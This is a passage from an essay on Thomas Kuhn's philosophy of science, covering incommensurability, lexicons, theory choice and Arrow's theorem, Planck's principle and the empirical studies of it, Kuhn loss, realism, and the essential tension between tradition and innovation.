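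Kuhn never claimed that translation fails completely, so Davidson's first argument does not apply to his considered view. He answered the remark about modern English by distinguishing learning a language from translating it. He agreed that people can, with enough effort and imagination, understand anything said in another language, but held that they do this by becoming bilingual. A historian who explains that Aristotle's word for motion also covered growth and decay is teaching readers a Greek term. Kuhn reserved "translation" for replacing each expression with another, following a manual, without ever turning a truth into a falsehood.

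Few professional translators could meet that standard, and Kuhn compared the difficulty to that of translating literature. This makes his claim easier to defend but less dramatic. Davidson's point about partial failure remains a problem for Kuhn, who needs some way to show that a disagreement about the Sun involves a difference in concepts.

### Force, mass and weight

Kuhn approached this question by looking at how people learn words. Most terms are used the same way before and after a revolution. The terms that make comparison difficult belong to small clusters, and people have to learn the terms in a cluster together. Kuhn called the incommensurability "local" because it is limited to these clusters.

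Kuhn's most detailed example was "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's mechanics. Students first learn to measure force with a spring balance, then learn "mass" in one of two ways. If the teacher introduces it through the second law, students measure a body's mass by how much a known force accelerates it, and they can then discover the law of gravity by observation. If the teacher introduces mass through gravitational attraction, they can discover the second law instead. Both groups get the same measurements and understand each other perfectly.

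If the Moon's motion did not fit the theory, Kuhn thought, students from the first group could consider changing the law of gravity, but their language would bind them to keep Newton's second law. The opposite would be true of the second group. If neither change worked, the students would have to change both laws together, but their vocabulary could not describe a world in which both were false. They would need new concepts, as physicists did when they adopted Einstein's theory.

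This meets Davidson's objection by identifying beliefs that people cannot give up without changing what their words mean. But Kuhn exaggerated how much language constrains scientists. In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed a change to Newtonian dynamics to explain the rotation of galaxies. Physicists have explored it both as a change to the second law and as a change to the law of gravity, and they understand both versions. Kuhn could reply that most students learn "mass" in several ways, as he acknowledged, and so are not tied to one law.

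### Lexicons and the growth of specialties

Kuhn was developing these ideas into a general theory when he died. According to Bojana Mladenović's *Editor's Introduction* to *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022), he had planned nine chapters for *The Plurality of Worlds* and had drafted five and part of a sixth.

The theory's central idea is the lexicon, a community's structured vocabulary of terms for kinds of thing. Under what Kuhn called the no-overlap principle, two kind terms may apply to the same thing only if one kind contains the other. "Dog" and "mammal" can apply to the same animal because all dogs are mammals, but "dog" and "cat" cannot. When Europeans discovered the platypus, which has fur and suckles its young but lays eggs, naturalists could not classify it and eventually had to revise their categories.

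A lexicon limits what its users can say and therefore which possible worlds they can describe. In normal science, researchers try to find out which of these worlds is the actual one. A revolution changes part of the lexicon and lets them describe worlds they could not describe before. This clarifies the claim that scientists work in different worlds. Kuhn still held that the world exists independently of people and can refute their hypotheses, but he denied that nature comes already divided into one correct set of kinds.

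Kuhn also used lexicons to explain the new specialties that he came to associate with revolutions. Each specialty develops its own lexicon, which makes it harder to communicate with other fields and so keeps the specialty separate, as barriers to interbreeding keep new species separate. Incommensurability can therefore exist between neighbouring fields of the same period, and it helps researchers to specialise.

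In 1962 Kuhn wrote that the supporters of rival paradigms always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes. According to Mladenović, he later came to think that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution can always understand each other, because they have had the same training and share most of their beliefs. On this later view, the break looks complete only to a historian who compares periods far apart.

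Commentators disagree about how much Kuhn changed his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some see a major transformation, while others, including Kuhn himself, see a more precise version of the original idea. Physics World's *Thomas Kuhn new insights into a revolutionary philosopher of science* credits the 2022 volume with bringing "much needed clarity" to his philosophy. Mladenović is more cautious about how much the drafts can settle. The missing chapters were to cover truth, rationality and progress.

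The no-overlap principle is doubtful even for established sciences. Most enzymes are proteins, but some are made of RNA, and many proteins are not enzymes. The two kinds overlap without either containing the other, and biochemists use both terms without difficulty. Kuhn might have answered that "enzyme" classifies molecules by what they do, since he treated kinds defined by function separately.

Kuhn also recognised that "mass" and "force" are unlike "dog" and "cat", because they belong to no hierarchy of kinds and have no contrasting terms. He called such terms "singletons" and thought they were especially important in the revolutions of mature sciences. His notes show that he was unsure whether the no-overlap principle applied to all of them. The theory as he left it therefore explains the change in "planet" better than the change in "mass".

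## How scientists choose between theories, and whether science progresses

If supporters of rival paradigms disagree about standards, it is unclear how they can have good reasons for choosing one paradigm over the other. Lakatos thought they could have no such reasons on Kuhn's account, and that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter of "mob psychology".

Kuhn had given his critics some grounds for this reading. He wrote in *Structure* that nobody can prove which of two paradigms is right, so scientists have to persuade one another. He thought Priestley was unreasonable to resist the oxygen theory for as long as he did, but he also thought no historian could find the point at which that resistance became unscientific. And he asked what better criterion there could be than the decision of the scientific group.

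In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay in the 1977 collection, Kuhn replied that the critics had totally misunderstood him. He had always believed that scientists choose theories for good reasons, and denied only that those reasons force them all to make the same choice at the same time.

### Five shared values

Kuhn picked out five characteristics of a good theory, without claiming that the list was complete:

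- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related parts of nature.
- Scope: its consequences extend far beyond what it was first designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated and confused.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relationships between known ones.

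These values are all standard, and Kuhn agreed with the traditional view that they are vital when scientists compare an established theory with a new one. But he thought each value was imprecise, so people could reasonably disagree about, for example, which theory is simpler. He also thought the values conflict, and that scientists have no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

Kuhn's main example was the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and the system Copernicus published in 1543. Accuracy could not settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Without other reasons to prefer a moving Earth, nobody would have made those improvements.

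Consistency favoured Ptolemy's theory because, in the accepted physics, a stationary Earth at the centre of the universe helped to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly across the sky. Anyone who claimed that the Earth moved had to do without these explanations.

Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's, but only in one sense. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but roughly every two years it reverses for several weeks. Ptolemy explained this by placing Mars on a small circle whose centre moves around a larger one. For Copernicus, Mars only appears to reverse, because the faster Earth overtakes it. He needed one circle for each planet to explain the general pattern, and Ptolemy needed two. But professional astronomers had to calculate exact positions, which took about as much work in either system. Using fewer circles mattered greatly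 to Kepler and Galileo, but most astronomers would more naturally have judged simplicity by how much work the calculations took.

Even a single value, such as accuracy, can favor different theories in different areas. Lavoisier's theory was more accurate about weights, and the phlogiston theory was more accurate about the similarity of metals, so chemists had to decide which mattered more.

Kuhn called the five characteristics values rather than rules because he concluded that they influence a choice without dictating it. Scientists apply them differently because they have different experience, temperaments and beliefs outside science. Kepler, for example, was drawn to Copernicus's system partly by Neoplatonic ideas. Such differences let the group spread its risk. If all astronomers had used the same cautious formula in 1543, they would have stayed with Ptolemy's system, and no one would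 have made Copernicus's accurate enough to convince them.

This is a good answer to Lakatos, since a mob does not argue about accuracy and scope. But it does not explain why anyone should care about these five qualities in particular. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects to calling them "values". Unlike people who disagree about a fact, two people can hold opposing values without either being mistaken, so the word suggests that scientists are free to choose their criteria. Kuhn could answer that someone who does not care about accuracy is not doing science, because he regarded these values as part of what makes an activity a science. That explains why scientists share them, but not why theories that have these qualities deserve belief.

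### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn believed that there are many acceptable ways to weigh the values against one another and no neutral way to choose among them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that there may be no acceptable way at all. He treated each value as a voter who ranks the rival theories from best to worst. Choosing a theory then becomes the same kind of problem as combining voters' preferences, which economists have studied in detail.

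Suppose that three criteria rank three theories as follows:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

A scientist might try to compare theories two at a time and prefer the one that most of the criteria favour. Accuracy and scope rank theory A above B, accuracy and simplicity rank B above C, and simplicity and scope rank C above A. This rule therefore yields no best theory, because whichever one the scientist chooses, two of the three criteria favour a rival.

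The problem is not peculiar to majority voting. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow laid down four conditions for a reasonable rule. Applied to theories, they are:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule yields an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
2. Weak Pareto (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto): if every criterion ranks one theory above another, so does the rule.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
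4. Non-dictatorship: no single criterion prevails every time it ranks one theory above another.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule that produces a consistent ranking can meet all four conditions.

One promising rule, a points system, breaks the third condition. It gives a theory two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a third. In the example, all three theories score three points. If scope ranked them A, C, B instead of C, A, B, A would have four points and B would still have three. A would move ahead of B only because C had dropped a place, even though every criterion still ranked A and B in the same order as before.

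A strict empiricist might prefer to drop the fourth condition and let accuracy always decide, with the other criteria used only to break ties. Okasha objected that someone would still have to settle the order in which those criteria break ties. His more serious objection was that all data contain random errors, so a theory can fit the data too well. A curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph fits the errors along with the underlying pattern, and will often predict new points badly.

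If Okasha's argument works, it is more damaging to the idea that theory choice is rational than anything Kuhn said. Kuhn could accept that two scientists who weigh the values differently are both rational. But if no way of combining the values meets minimal standards, neither scientist is rational, even on a more tolerant idea of rationality.

Arrow's result does not apply to a choice between two theories, because majority voting then meets all four conditions. Most of Kuhn's own examples were choices of this kind. But scientists often face more than two options. If two quantities rise and fall together, for instance, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

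### Ways around the theorem

Okasha's preferred solution came from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that Arrow's result depends on how little information the rule receives. A ranking shows that one theory is simpler than another, but not how much simpler. Measuring each criterion more finely does not always help, because the rule also needs some way to compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another. If scope and accuracy each have a natural zero and cannot be negative, acceptable rules exist, because a scientist can compare theories by percentages and say, for example, that one has 10 per cent less scope than its rival but is 15 per cent more accurate.

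One such rule is the Bayesian method, which ranks theories by multiplying two numbers. The prior probability measures how plausible a theory was before the evidence, and the likelihood measures how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. Suppose theory A has a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.2, while B has a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.6. The products are 0.10 and 0.12, so B ranks higher. If A's prior were 0.7, its product would be 0.14 and A would rank higher, although A would still have the higher prior and B the higher likelihood. The method avoids Arrow's result because it uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order.

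This escape leads back to Kuhn, because once a rule can use richer information, many rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions, and scientists again have to choose among them. Bayesians have arguments for their own rule, but two Bayesians may still start with different priors. The richer information also may not often exist. Okasha accepted that scientists may have only rankings for the large-scale choices Kuhn wrote about. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could measure differences in fruitfulness. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga pressed this objection. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) replied that they hardly disagreed, since he had claimed only that the escape works in some cases.

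Michael Morreau, another philosopher, disputed the first condition instead. He argued that although voters could always have had different preferences, some criteria could not have ranked the theories differently. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, that is because of what the two theories say, and no observation could have reversed it. Different data, however, might have made the other theory more accurate. A rule for choosing between theories therefore does not have to handle every possible combination of rankings, although Arrow's proof assumes it must.

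Okasha conceded this point but denied that it removes the threat. Mathematicians and economists have derived results like Arrow's from weaker assumptions, and in 2015 nobody had settled whether any of these results applies when some rankings are fixed and others vary. The economist John Weymark had found a partial answer. With two criteria that never rank theories equal, acceptable rules exist, but among any three theories, one criterion alone always decides the ranking of at least one pair.

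A simple rule of this kind shows the drawback. Suppose simplicity always ranks three theories A, B, C, in that order, while accuracy may rank them in any order. The rule always puts A first and lets accuracy decide between B and C. It meets Arrow's other three conditions, since neither criterion prevails every time. But no scientist would accept it, because A would win however badly it fitted the evidence. A rule can therefore meet the formal conditions and still be unreasonable.

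Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposed that scientists should grade theories, as reviewers grade grant applications. Grades on a common scale carry more information than rankings, and with such grades infinitely many rules satisfy conditions much like Arrow's. He favoured a rule called Majority Judgment, which compares theories by their middle grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side.

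In his example, an astronomer around 1600 gives Ptolemy "good" for accuracy, "good" for consistency and "fair" for simplicity. Copernicus gets "good", "bad" and "very good". Both have a middle grade of "good", and Ptolemy wins the tie because his other grades are closer together. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus wins. The method assumes that "good" means the same for simplicity as for accuracy, a kind of comparison that Stegenga doubted scientists can often make. If they can make it, two astronomers can agree on every grade and still choose different theories because they weight the values differently, as Kuhn described.

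Scientists who argue about whether a gain in simplicity is worth a loss of accuracy are using more than rankings of theories, so Arrow's theorem is a weak reason to think they choose irrationally. It is a better reason to distrust any method of choosing theories that uses only rankings.

### Must the old scientists die first?

The German physicist Max Planck, who began the quantum revolution, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. Kuhn quoted this remark in *Structure*, but he thought most scientists could be persuaded in one way or another.

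In 1978, Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim against the reception of Darwin's theory in Britain. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. Among those who accepted evolution in that decade, age had no bearing on how soon they did. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Planck was therefore partly right about the last holdouts. But most of the scientists changed their minds within ten years, too quickly for one generation to have replaced another.

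Older scientists are sometimes quicker than younger ones to accept a new theory. The sociologist Peter Messeri studied the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find out when each accepted that the continents move. Those who did so by 1963, while the idea was still disreputable, had on average been in the profession nineteen years longer than those who did not. Younger scientists were quicker to accept it only after opinion had begun to shift in 1966. Messeri reasoned that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and that established scientists are better able to take that risk. Perrin's study of the chemical revolution also counts against Planck, since it found no tendency for younger scientists to shift first.

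All of these studies looked at theories that scientists eventually accepted. If senior scientists sometimes suppress a good idea permanently, that idea will not appear in such data.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, asked what happens to a field when its leading figure dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each article on which the scientist was the last author (usually the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death, they used an algorithm to find other articles on similar subjects, based on their words and index terms. This gave them 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on factors such as the scientist's age and the original article's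 journal, year and citations. They needed this comparison because activity in a subfield tends to rise and then decline whether or not its leading figure dies.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer articles in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the outsiders had fully made up for the collaborators' decline. The outsiders published about 38 per cent more articles that ranked in the most-cited 1 per cent, but no more little-cited articles. Many of them came from other fields, and the growth came from articles that cited no earlier work from the subfield.

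The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Fewer than 1 per cent of them sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging a leading figure itself deterred outsiders. They also found signs that fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

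This is strong evidence that eminent scientists can hold back new work in their fields, but weaker evidence for Planck's original claim. The newcomers mostly worked on mainstream topics in their new subfields, which the paper describes as normal science. The study also did not measure whether anyone had tried and failed to convince the stars.

Young scientists may still be more willing to try new ideas during normal science. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* traced new ideas through the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and found that younger scientists were more likely to build on them. The teams most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author.

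### Kuhn loss and the measure of progress

Scientists could choose theories for good reasons without science getting better over time. Kuhn noticed that the winners of a revolution will always call it progress, since they train the next generation and write the textbooks. He therefore needed a measure of progress that did not depend on their opinion, and he chose puzzle-solving ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a new paradigm must solve most of the anomalies that brought down the old one and keep much of its predecessor's ability to solve problems.

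A new theory need not explain everything its predecessor explained. Philosophers call an explanation lost in this way a Kuhn loss. Chemists lost their explanation of why metals are alike when they abandoned the phlogiston theory, and astronomers lost an explanation when they adopted Newton's theory. René Descartes had held that the planets all travel around the Sun in the same direction because a whirlpool of matter carries them. Newton's laws allow a planet to orbit either way, and Newton attributed the shared direction to God. Astronomers could explain it again once they came to think that the Sun and planets had formed from a single rotating cloud. Chemists now explain the likeness of metals by electrons that move freely between the atoms.

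Kuhn loss makes progress harder to measure, because someone has to decide whether the puzzles a field gains outweigh those it loses. Supporters of rival paradigms may disagree about that, just as they disagree about how much simplicity should count. But Kuhn added that a new theory keeps nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems, so what is lost is mostly qualitative explanation. Both sides can usually check whether a planet is where a theory predicts. His measure of progress is therefore fairly secure for the exact sciences, but less so for fields that mainly aim to explain.

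In the 1969 Postscript, Kuhn suggested that an observer with no stake in either of two theories from the history of a mature science should be able to tell which came later by comparing the precision of their predictions and the number of problems they solve. If later theories regularly did better on these criteria, scientific development would have a direction, as biological evolution does.

Kuhn took the comparison with evolution seriously. In Darwin's theory, species adapt to their surroundings and become more specialised and diverse, but they are not approaching an ideal organism. Kuhn thought science likewise develops away from its primitive beginnings, as scientists replace theories with others that solve more puzzles. He saw no need to suppose that it is also moving towards a complete and true account of nature.

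### Relativism and realism

Kuhn had mentioned that a leading scientist's nationality or personality can affect how a revolution turns out. Some sociologists and historians developed this into the thesis that social and political factors always decide scientific disputes. Kuhn rejected that thesis, and in a 1991 lecture he called such claims "an example of deconstruction gone mad". He thought nearly all the factors that settle a dispute come from within science, above all the puzzle-solving power of the competing theories.

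Kuhn's remark about the decision of the scientific group still seems to invite relativism, because a group can decide badly. In 1948 the Soviet authorities imposed Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity on biologists and suppressed genetics. Kuhn answered such cases in *Structure*, where he wrote that scientists must not appeal to heads of state or to the general public. He trusted the judgement of trained specialists who are free to argue among themselves. But such a group could make a mistake without outside pressure, and if its decision were the highest criterion, there would be no basis for calling it a mistake. Kuhn's puzzle-solving measure resists relativism better, because a group can be wrong about how many problems its theory solves.

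Realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, think Kuhn should have linked puzzle-solving power to truth. Putnam argued in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. On this view, puzzle-solving power matters because it is evidence of truth. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, argues that Kuhn gave no such justification for his five values. For Sankey, scientists should follow norms of method because those norms are reliable ways to reach the truth. He accepts that scientists must still judge which norms are relevant and how much each counts, so even a realist must allow for some of the disagreement Kuhn described.

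The weaker of Kuhn's two arguments against the idea that science approaches the truth is that nobody can step outside all theories and compare one directly with nature. He therefore doubted that it made sense to call a theory close to the truth. This argument is weaker because people often have good indirect evidence for things they cannot check directly. For example, a detective can have good reason to believe that someone committed a crime that nobody saw.

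Kuhn also drew on history to argue against the idea that science approaches the truth. If it did, successive theories should agree more and more about what the world contains. He accepted that Newton's mechanics solves puzzles better than Aristotle's, and Einstein's better than Newton's. But he saw no consistent direction in their accounts of what exists, and thought that in some important respects Einstein's general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. Larry Laudan later added a list of once-successful theories built around things, such as caloric, that scientists now think do not exist.

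The British philosopher John Worrall answered in 1989 that scientists keep more of their old theories than these examples suggest. Fresnel took light to be a vibration in an elastic medium that fills space, and used this idea to calculate how much light a glass surface reflects. Physicists no longer believe in the medium, but the same equations follow from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Worrall concluded that science makes lasting progress in describing the structure of the world, even when scientists are wrong about what has that structure. Kuhn could object, as he did about Newton's mass, that the symbols now stand for different things. Worrall's claim is compatible with this, but it applies only to theories whose equations survive, which excludes a largely qualitative theory such as phlogiston.

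## The essential tension: why commitment to tradition produces innovation

In Kuhn's account, scientists learn to extend a tradition and seldom try to overthrow it, yet he called the sciences "the most consistently revolutionary of all human activities". In 1959 he first tried to explain how both could be true, speaking to an audience that mostly thought conformity stifled creativity.

### The Utah conference

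The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 frightened the US government into spending heavily on science education. According to Nye, the University of Utah's conference on scientific talent was one of many efforts to define and promote scientific creativity. Psychologists there praised divergent thinking, the ability to think in new directions. Kindi's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* traces similar views to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who thought in 1950 that mass education discouraged creative personalities by stressing conformity.

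Kuhn agreed that science needs divergent thinking, and that its greatest episodes involve a lot of it. But he thought convergent thinking, which works towards an answer within accepted methods, was just as necessary. He concluded that, because the two conflict, the best scientists have to tolerate a tension that can become almost unbearable.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Science students learn from textbooks and model solutions and hardly ever meet rival views, so they begin research deeply committed to one tradition.
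2. A field advances quickly only after its members have reached a consensus.
3. Researchers attempt the hardest puzzles of a tradition only if they are sure that a solution exists.
4. Work on such puzzles gives researchers precise expectations, and only people with precise expectations can tell that something has gone wrong.
5. In a mature science, new theories begin when someone recognises that something has gone wrong with existing beliefs.
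6. Therefore the people most likely to break a tradition are those who are firmly rooted in it.

Kuhn pointed out that scientific training looks odd beside that of other creative fields. Physics and chemistry students read almost no research papers until they are close to starting their own doctoral work. Nobody asks them to read the classics of their subject, where they might find other ways of seeing its problems. Their textbooks show them solved problems and then set very similar ones. Kuhn could think of no better way to produce fixed habits of mind, and he knew that even mildly liberal educators would dislike it. Yet the fields that trained people this way had been extraordinarily innovative.

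### Neptune

Kuhn used the discovery of Neptune to show why researchers need confidence in their theory. Astronomers had recorded Uranus as a star 17 times before William Herschel discovered it in 1781 (Krajnović, 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). These records gave later astronomers a long run of positions to compare with Newton's theory, and no orbit fitted them all. By the mid-1840s, Uranus was about two minutes of arc from its calculated position, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width.

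Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravitation held exactly so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept the law and supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. The disturbance was tiny. Let m be the mass of the unknown planet, M the mass of the Sun, R the distance from Uranus to the Sun and d the distance between the two planets. The planet's pull on Uranus, as a fraction of the Sun's pull, is then

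(m/M) × (R/d)².

In modern figures, Neptune has about 1/19,400 of the Sun's mass. Uranus is 19.2 astronomical units from the Sun, and Neptune comes within 10.9 astronomical units of Uranus. Even at its strongest, Neptune's pull on Uranus is therefore only about one six-thousandth of the Sun's. Le Verrier had to work backwards from the effects of this pull to the position of a planet whose mass and orbit he did not know. In September 1846 he sent his prediction to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found, within a degree of the predicted place, an object that was missing from a new star map. The next night they saw that it had moved.

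Kuhn suggested that astronomers would not have developed the elaborate mathematics of how planets disturb one another's orbits unless they had assumed that Newton's dynamics would explain the observations down to the last detail. Without that assurance, he thought, nobody would have found Neptune.

The case also supports his claim about precise expectations. In *Closing the Loop*, Smith lists seven methods of calculating planetary orbits that Newton knew around 1680, all accurate to about five minutes of arc. An astronomer using any of them would have had no reason to worry about an error of two minutes.

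In 1795 the French astronomer Michel Lalande measured Neptune's position twice, 48 hours apart, for his uncle Jérôme's star catalogue. The measurements disagreed. According to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn’t always the best astronomy policy*, he decided the first was a mistake, and neither man seems to have considered that the "star" had moved. Galle and d'Arrest, who were looking for a planet, recognised Neptune as one within a day.

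Neptune is an odd example for Kuhn's conclusion, because its discovery did not break a tradition. It added a planet and strengthened astronomers' trust in Newton. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) cites it as a discovery of the highest daring but no great systematic importance.

Mercury is a better example. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Later astronomers put the excess at about 43 seconds of arc per century. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for a planet there and found nothing. Einstein's general relativity explains the excess. As Kuhn's argument predicts, nobody could have isolated such a small failure without generations of calculation within Newton's theory. But the anomaly did not lead Einstein to his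 theory, so the case supports Kuhn's claim about how scientists find anomalies more than it supports his claim about how new theories begin.

### How sure do researchers have to be?

Smith's history of gravity research suggests that Kuhn asked for more certainty than scientists need. He argues that astronomers compared their calculations with observations mainly to find out what other forces were at work. To do this, they assumed Newton's theory and treated a discrepancy as a sign that they had left something out. Any source they proposed also had to have other effects that they could confirm. They then added it to their calculations and looked for the next, usually smaller, discrepancy.

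This procedure requires astronomers to use the theory consistently, but they need not be sure it is true. Newton himself said his theory was open to revision. Scientists also take on problems that may have no solution, as medical researchers do when they look for a cure. Polanyi thought scientists should be willing to waste some resources if this leads to deeper problems. Kuhn was probably right that few people will spend years on a difficult calculation if they expect it to fail, but a good chance of success may be enough to motivate them.

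### Did consensus cause the success?

Kuhn drew most of his evidence from sciences that had succeeded, which makes it hard to tell whether commitment helped them. If other fields had the same commitment and stagnated, his sample would not show it. Medicine may be such a field. For centuries, European universities taught it largely from the works of Galen, a second-century Greek physician, and this tradition was slow to produce the kind of innovation Kuhn had in mind. He could answer that Galen's followers had few precise predictions to compare with their observations. This is reasonable, but it means that commitment to a tradition is productive only when the tradition is already good at prediction.

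Success may also cause consensus, since people tend to agree on a theory that works. Kuhn's main example, optics before and after Newton, cannot show which caused the other, because Newton gave the field both a better theory and something to agree on.

The same problem affects his claim about education. Physicists who trained on textbook problems also had powerful theories and good instruments, and any of these might explain their success. A fairer test would compare the later research of students who learned only the accepted solutions with that of students in the same science who also studied rival views, but Kuhn had no such comparison.

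### Could rival schools do better?

Feyerabend had argued that scientists need rival theories to recognise some anomalies, and a case from the history of optics supports his view. In 1819 the French Academy of Sciences judged a competition that Augustin Fresnel had entered with his wave theory of light. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that, if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear at the centre of a small round disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and found the spot.

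Fresnel had not drawn this consequence from his own theory. Poisson had a motive to look for it because he thought the theory was false, and his attempt to refute it produced striking evidence against the particle theory he preferred. But he could derive the consequence only because Fresnel's theory was exact and both men had learned the same mathematics. The schools that competed before Newton had neither advantage. Kuhn therefore has a good case against competition between vague theories, but a weaker one against competition between precise ones.

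Lakatos offered a way to combine commitment with competition. *Editors' Introduction* (Heinze and Münch, 2016) describes his view that science can benefit if researchers do all they can to protect their own programme and leave criticism of it to their competitors. Each group then has the persistence that Kuhn valued, although the field as a whole has no consensus.

### Outsiders and newcomers

Herschel, who first noticed that Uranus was not an ordinary star, earned his living as a musician. He was surveying the sky with a telescope he had built himself, and he had no theoretical reason to expect a planet. But he knew that a star should look like a point, and Uranus looked like a small disc. At first he took it for a comet. In this case, a good instrument and one simple expectation were enough to show that something was unusual.

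Kuhn himself made another observation that is awkward for the claim that commitment to tradition produces innovation. In *Structure* he wrote that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always very young or very new to the field. John Dalton, for example, was a meteorologist who came to his atomic theory by asking how water absorbs gases. Kuhn thought that newcomers see more easily when the old rules no longer work because they have had less practice with them.

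This evidence counts against Kuhn's conclusion if he meant that the most committed individuals are the most likely to break a tradition. But newcomers often solve problems that more established researchers have made precise. Einstein was a 26-year-old patent examiner when he published the special theory of relativity in 1905, but he had a physics degree and was working on a conflict between mechanics and electrodynamics that leading physicists had studied for years. The outsiders whom Azoulay and colleagues found entering fields after a star scientist had died were also trained researchers. Commitment to a tradition may therefore produce innovation in a community even when the innovator is one of its less committed members.

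### One scientist or the whole group?

In the main text of the Utah essay, Kuhn mostly describes individuals. He writes that a successful scientist must very often be a traditionalist and an iconoclast at the same time. Kindi reads him as asking for both qualities in individual scientists and in the community.

Kuhn qualifies that passage in a footnote, saying that, strictly speaking, only the professional group has to show both characteristics simultaneously. Some members may be more traditional and others more iconoclastic, and they can contribute in different ways. He thought this weakened the tension without removing it, because education, professional norms and the work itself pull every member in both directions to some extent.

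The footnote makes the argument more plausible, since a group can contain a Le Verrier who persists with the accepted theory and an Einstein who replaces it. It also changes the advice Kuhn could offer the psychologists. If no individual needs to combine both qualities in full, selecting people for divergent thinking alone might fill a profession with people who are good at starting new approaches and bad at finding where the old ones fail. The organisers would have needed to ask what mixture of people a science needs. Kuhn did not say which mixture was right, and philosophers later built formal models to study the question.

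### Basic science and invention

In a postscript written after he read the other participants' papers, Kuhn said his argument applied strictly only to basic science, in which researchers have usually been fairly free to choose problems to which their paradigm clearly applies. Inventors and applied scientists often have to work on whatever society, business or the military wants, such as a cure for a disease or an alloy for rocket engines, whether or not the relevant science is advanced enough.

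Kuhn thought applied scientists might therefore benefit from a broader and less rigid education. His example was Thomas Edison, who developed his electric light when scientists agreed that the arc light, which was far too bright for a living room, could not be "subdivided" into many small lamps. Kuhn suggested that Edison's personality was ideal for an inventor but may have kept him from fundamental achievements in basic science. Edison scorned scientists but sometimes proposed sweeping scientific theories of his own.

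Edison's example is less clear than Kuhn made it sound. Edison saw that he needed lamps with a high resistance, which give the same power with less current. The heat lost in the supply wires is proportional to the square of the current, so halving the current cuts the loss to a quarter. Although Edison ignored the experts' conclusions, he relied on established electrical laws, and he employed Francis Upton, who had studied physics and mathematics, to help with the calculations.

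Kuhn ended by saying he suspected that the psychologists were really looking for inventors, whom the United States already produced in abundance, and might be neglecting the qualities of basic scientists, whom it had been much less good at producing. He admitted that the distinctions between basic research, applied research and invention needed far more study. Nye observes that it is now harder to tell fundamental scientists from applied ones, so it is uncertain how far Kuhn's argument extends.

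### Polanyi on discipline and rebellion

Polanyi found a similar tension in the standards scientists use to judge one another's work. A contribution must be plausible and have scientific value, which depends on its accuracy, its importance to the rest of the science and the interest of its subject. Scientists also value originality, which Polanyi measured by how much a discovery surprises them. Plausibility and scientific value encourage conformity, while originality encourages dissent. Polanyi concluded that the profession has to hold scientists to its accepted beliefs while rewarding them for going against some of them.

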